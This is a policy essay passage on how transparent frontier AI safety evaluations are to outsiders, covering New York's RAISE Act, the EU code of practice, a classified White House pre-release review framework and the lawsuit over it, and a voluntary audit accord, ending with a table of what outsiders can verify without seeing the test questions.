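Even readers who fully trusted a test score often couldn't tell whether it should have stopped a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company scored as much as 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe". Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count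 as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to repeat them. It would also have allowed "appropriate redactions" from the published safety protocol, for reasons including public safety, trade secrets and privacy. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, so its final redaction rule is probably similar to California's.

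Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce those risks. Companies can leave sensitive commercial information out of the summary, along with anything that would undermine their safety or security measures.

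The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The input to a ChemBio test normally contains a test question, so the Office would see some of the questions. If eight of the 100 yeast questions had wrong official answers, five random samples would include at least one of them only about a third of the time. The Office's experts would also need to see the official answer to notice the mistake, and the code doesn't expressly require companies to include it. Still, an official who asked for 30 samples and the matching answers could do much the same check as the two yeast specialists.

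Bowen and colleagues recommend something similar for developers everywhere. If a company cannot publish its methods and results in detail for security reasons, they want the company to share them with a government body that can check them. The public would then have to trust that body, which is easier if it publishes its rules and conclusions.

### The White House's unpublished framework

The US government has kept its rules for testing AI models secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies for access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the order also called for classified benchmarks of "advanced cyber capabilities". The order is therefore a precedent for secret government tests, but not necessarily for chemical and biological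 ones.

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework for these reviews. The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and the thresholds for deciding which models to cover were classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either term. It excluded open models. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

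By September, critics from left and right wanted the framework released. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had read the framework, since the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking for the framework to be published. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place.

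Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that officials can now influence which models reach the public, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

The government replied on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the framework is seven pages long. The government withheld it on grounds including national security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. Most of the other records were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release. Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

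The case for classifying the benchmarks is reasonable, but it is weaker for hiding the whole framework. A company that knew the exact threshold could try to build a model that scored just below it, but at least three of the companies with the most to gain from this had already read a draft. The government could publish the rules for choosing, testing and reporting on models, and black out the thresholds and anything that would reveal a test question.

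The government now tells the public less about the tests it runs. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or toned down as a result, while others hope that the centre will gain influence and money. Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the findings.

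In September, six technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord that calls for independent audits. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it covers biological and chemical threats but has no formal enforcement mechanism. The auditors check whether the companies' internal controls work, and a committee of each company's board reviews the auditors' reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. An auditor could read a company's ChemBio questions, but the published terms don't require this or commit the companies to publishing the audit.

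### What outsiders can check without the questions

How much readers have to trust the company or its evaluator depends on the claim.

| Claim | What an outsider can check without the questions | What someone has to read the questions to check |
|---|---|---|
| The tester ran the test fairly | Model version, settings, refusal rate, and whether another organisation got a similar score | Whether the marking rejected good answers |
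| The test is hard enough | Expert scores, the score from guessing, and how far apart the models are | Whether the questions are hard because of the science or because of bad wording |
| The official answers are correct | A rough upper limit on the share of errors, from the best model's score | How many answers are wrong |
| The questions are relevant | The broad subject and the kind of attacker | Whether they cover problems that would stop that attacker |
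| The company kept its promise | Whether the score crossed a threshold that the company had published in advance | Whether the threshold makes sense for these questions |

Outsiders can check most of the first two claims if the company reports its methods in full and another organisation has tested the same model. They can check very little about correctness or relevance, even with good reporting about the model.

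Those gaps matter most when a company uses a low score to argue that its model is safe, because a faulty answer key or hard but irrelevant questions can also lower the score. A specialist who works for neither the company nor the test's makers should read the questions and publish how many are wrong or irrelevant before readers accept such a claim.
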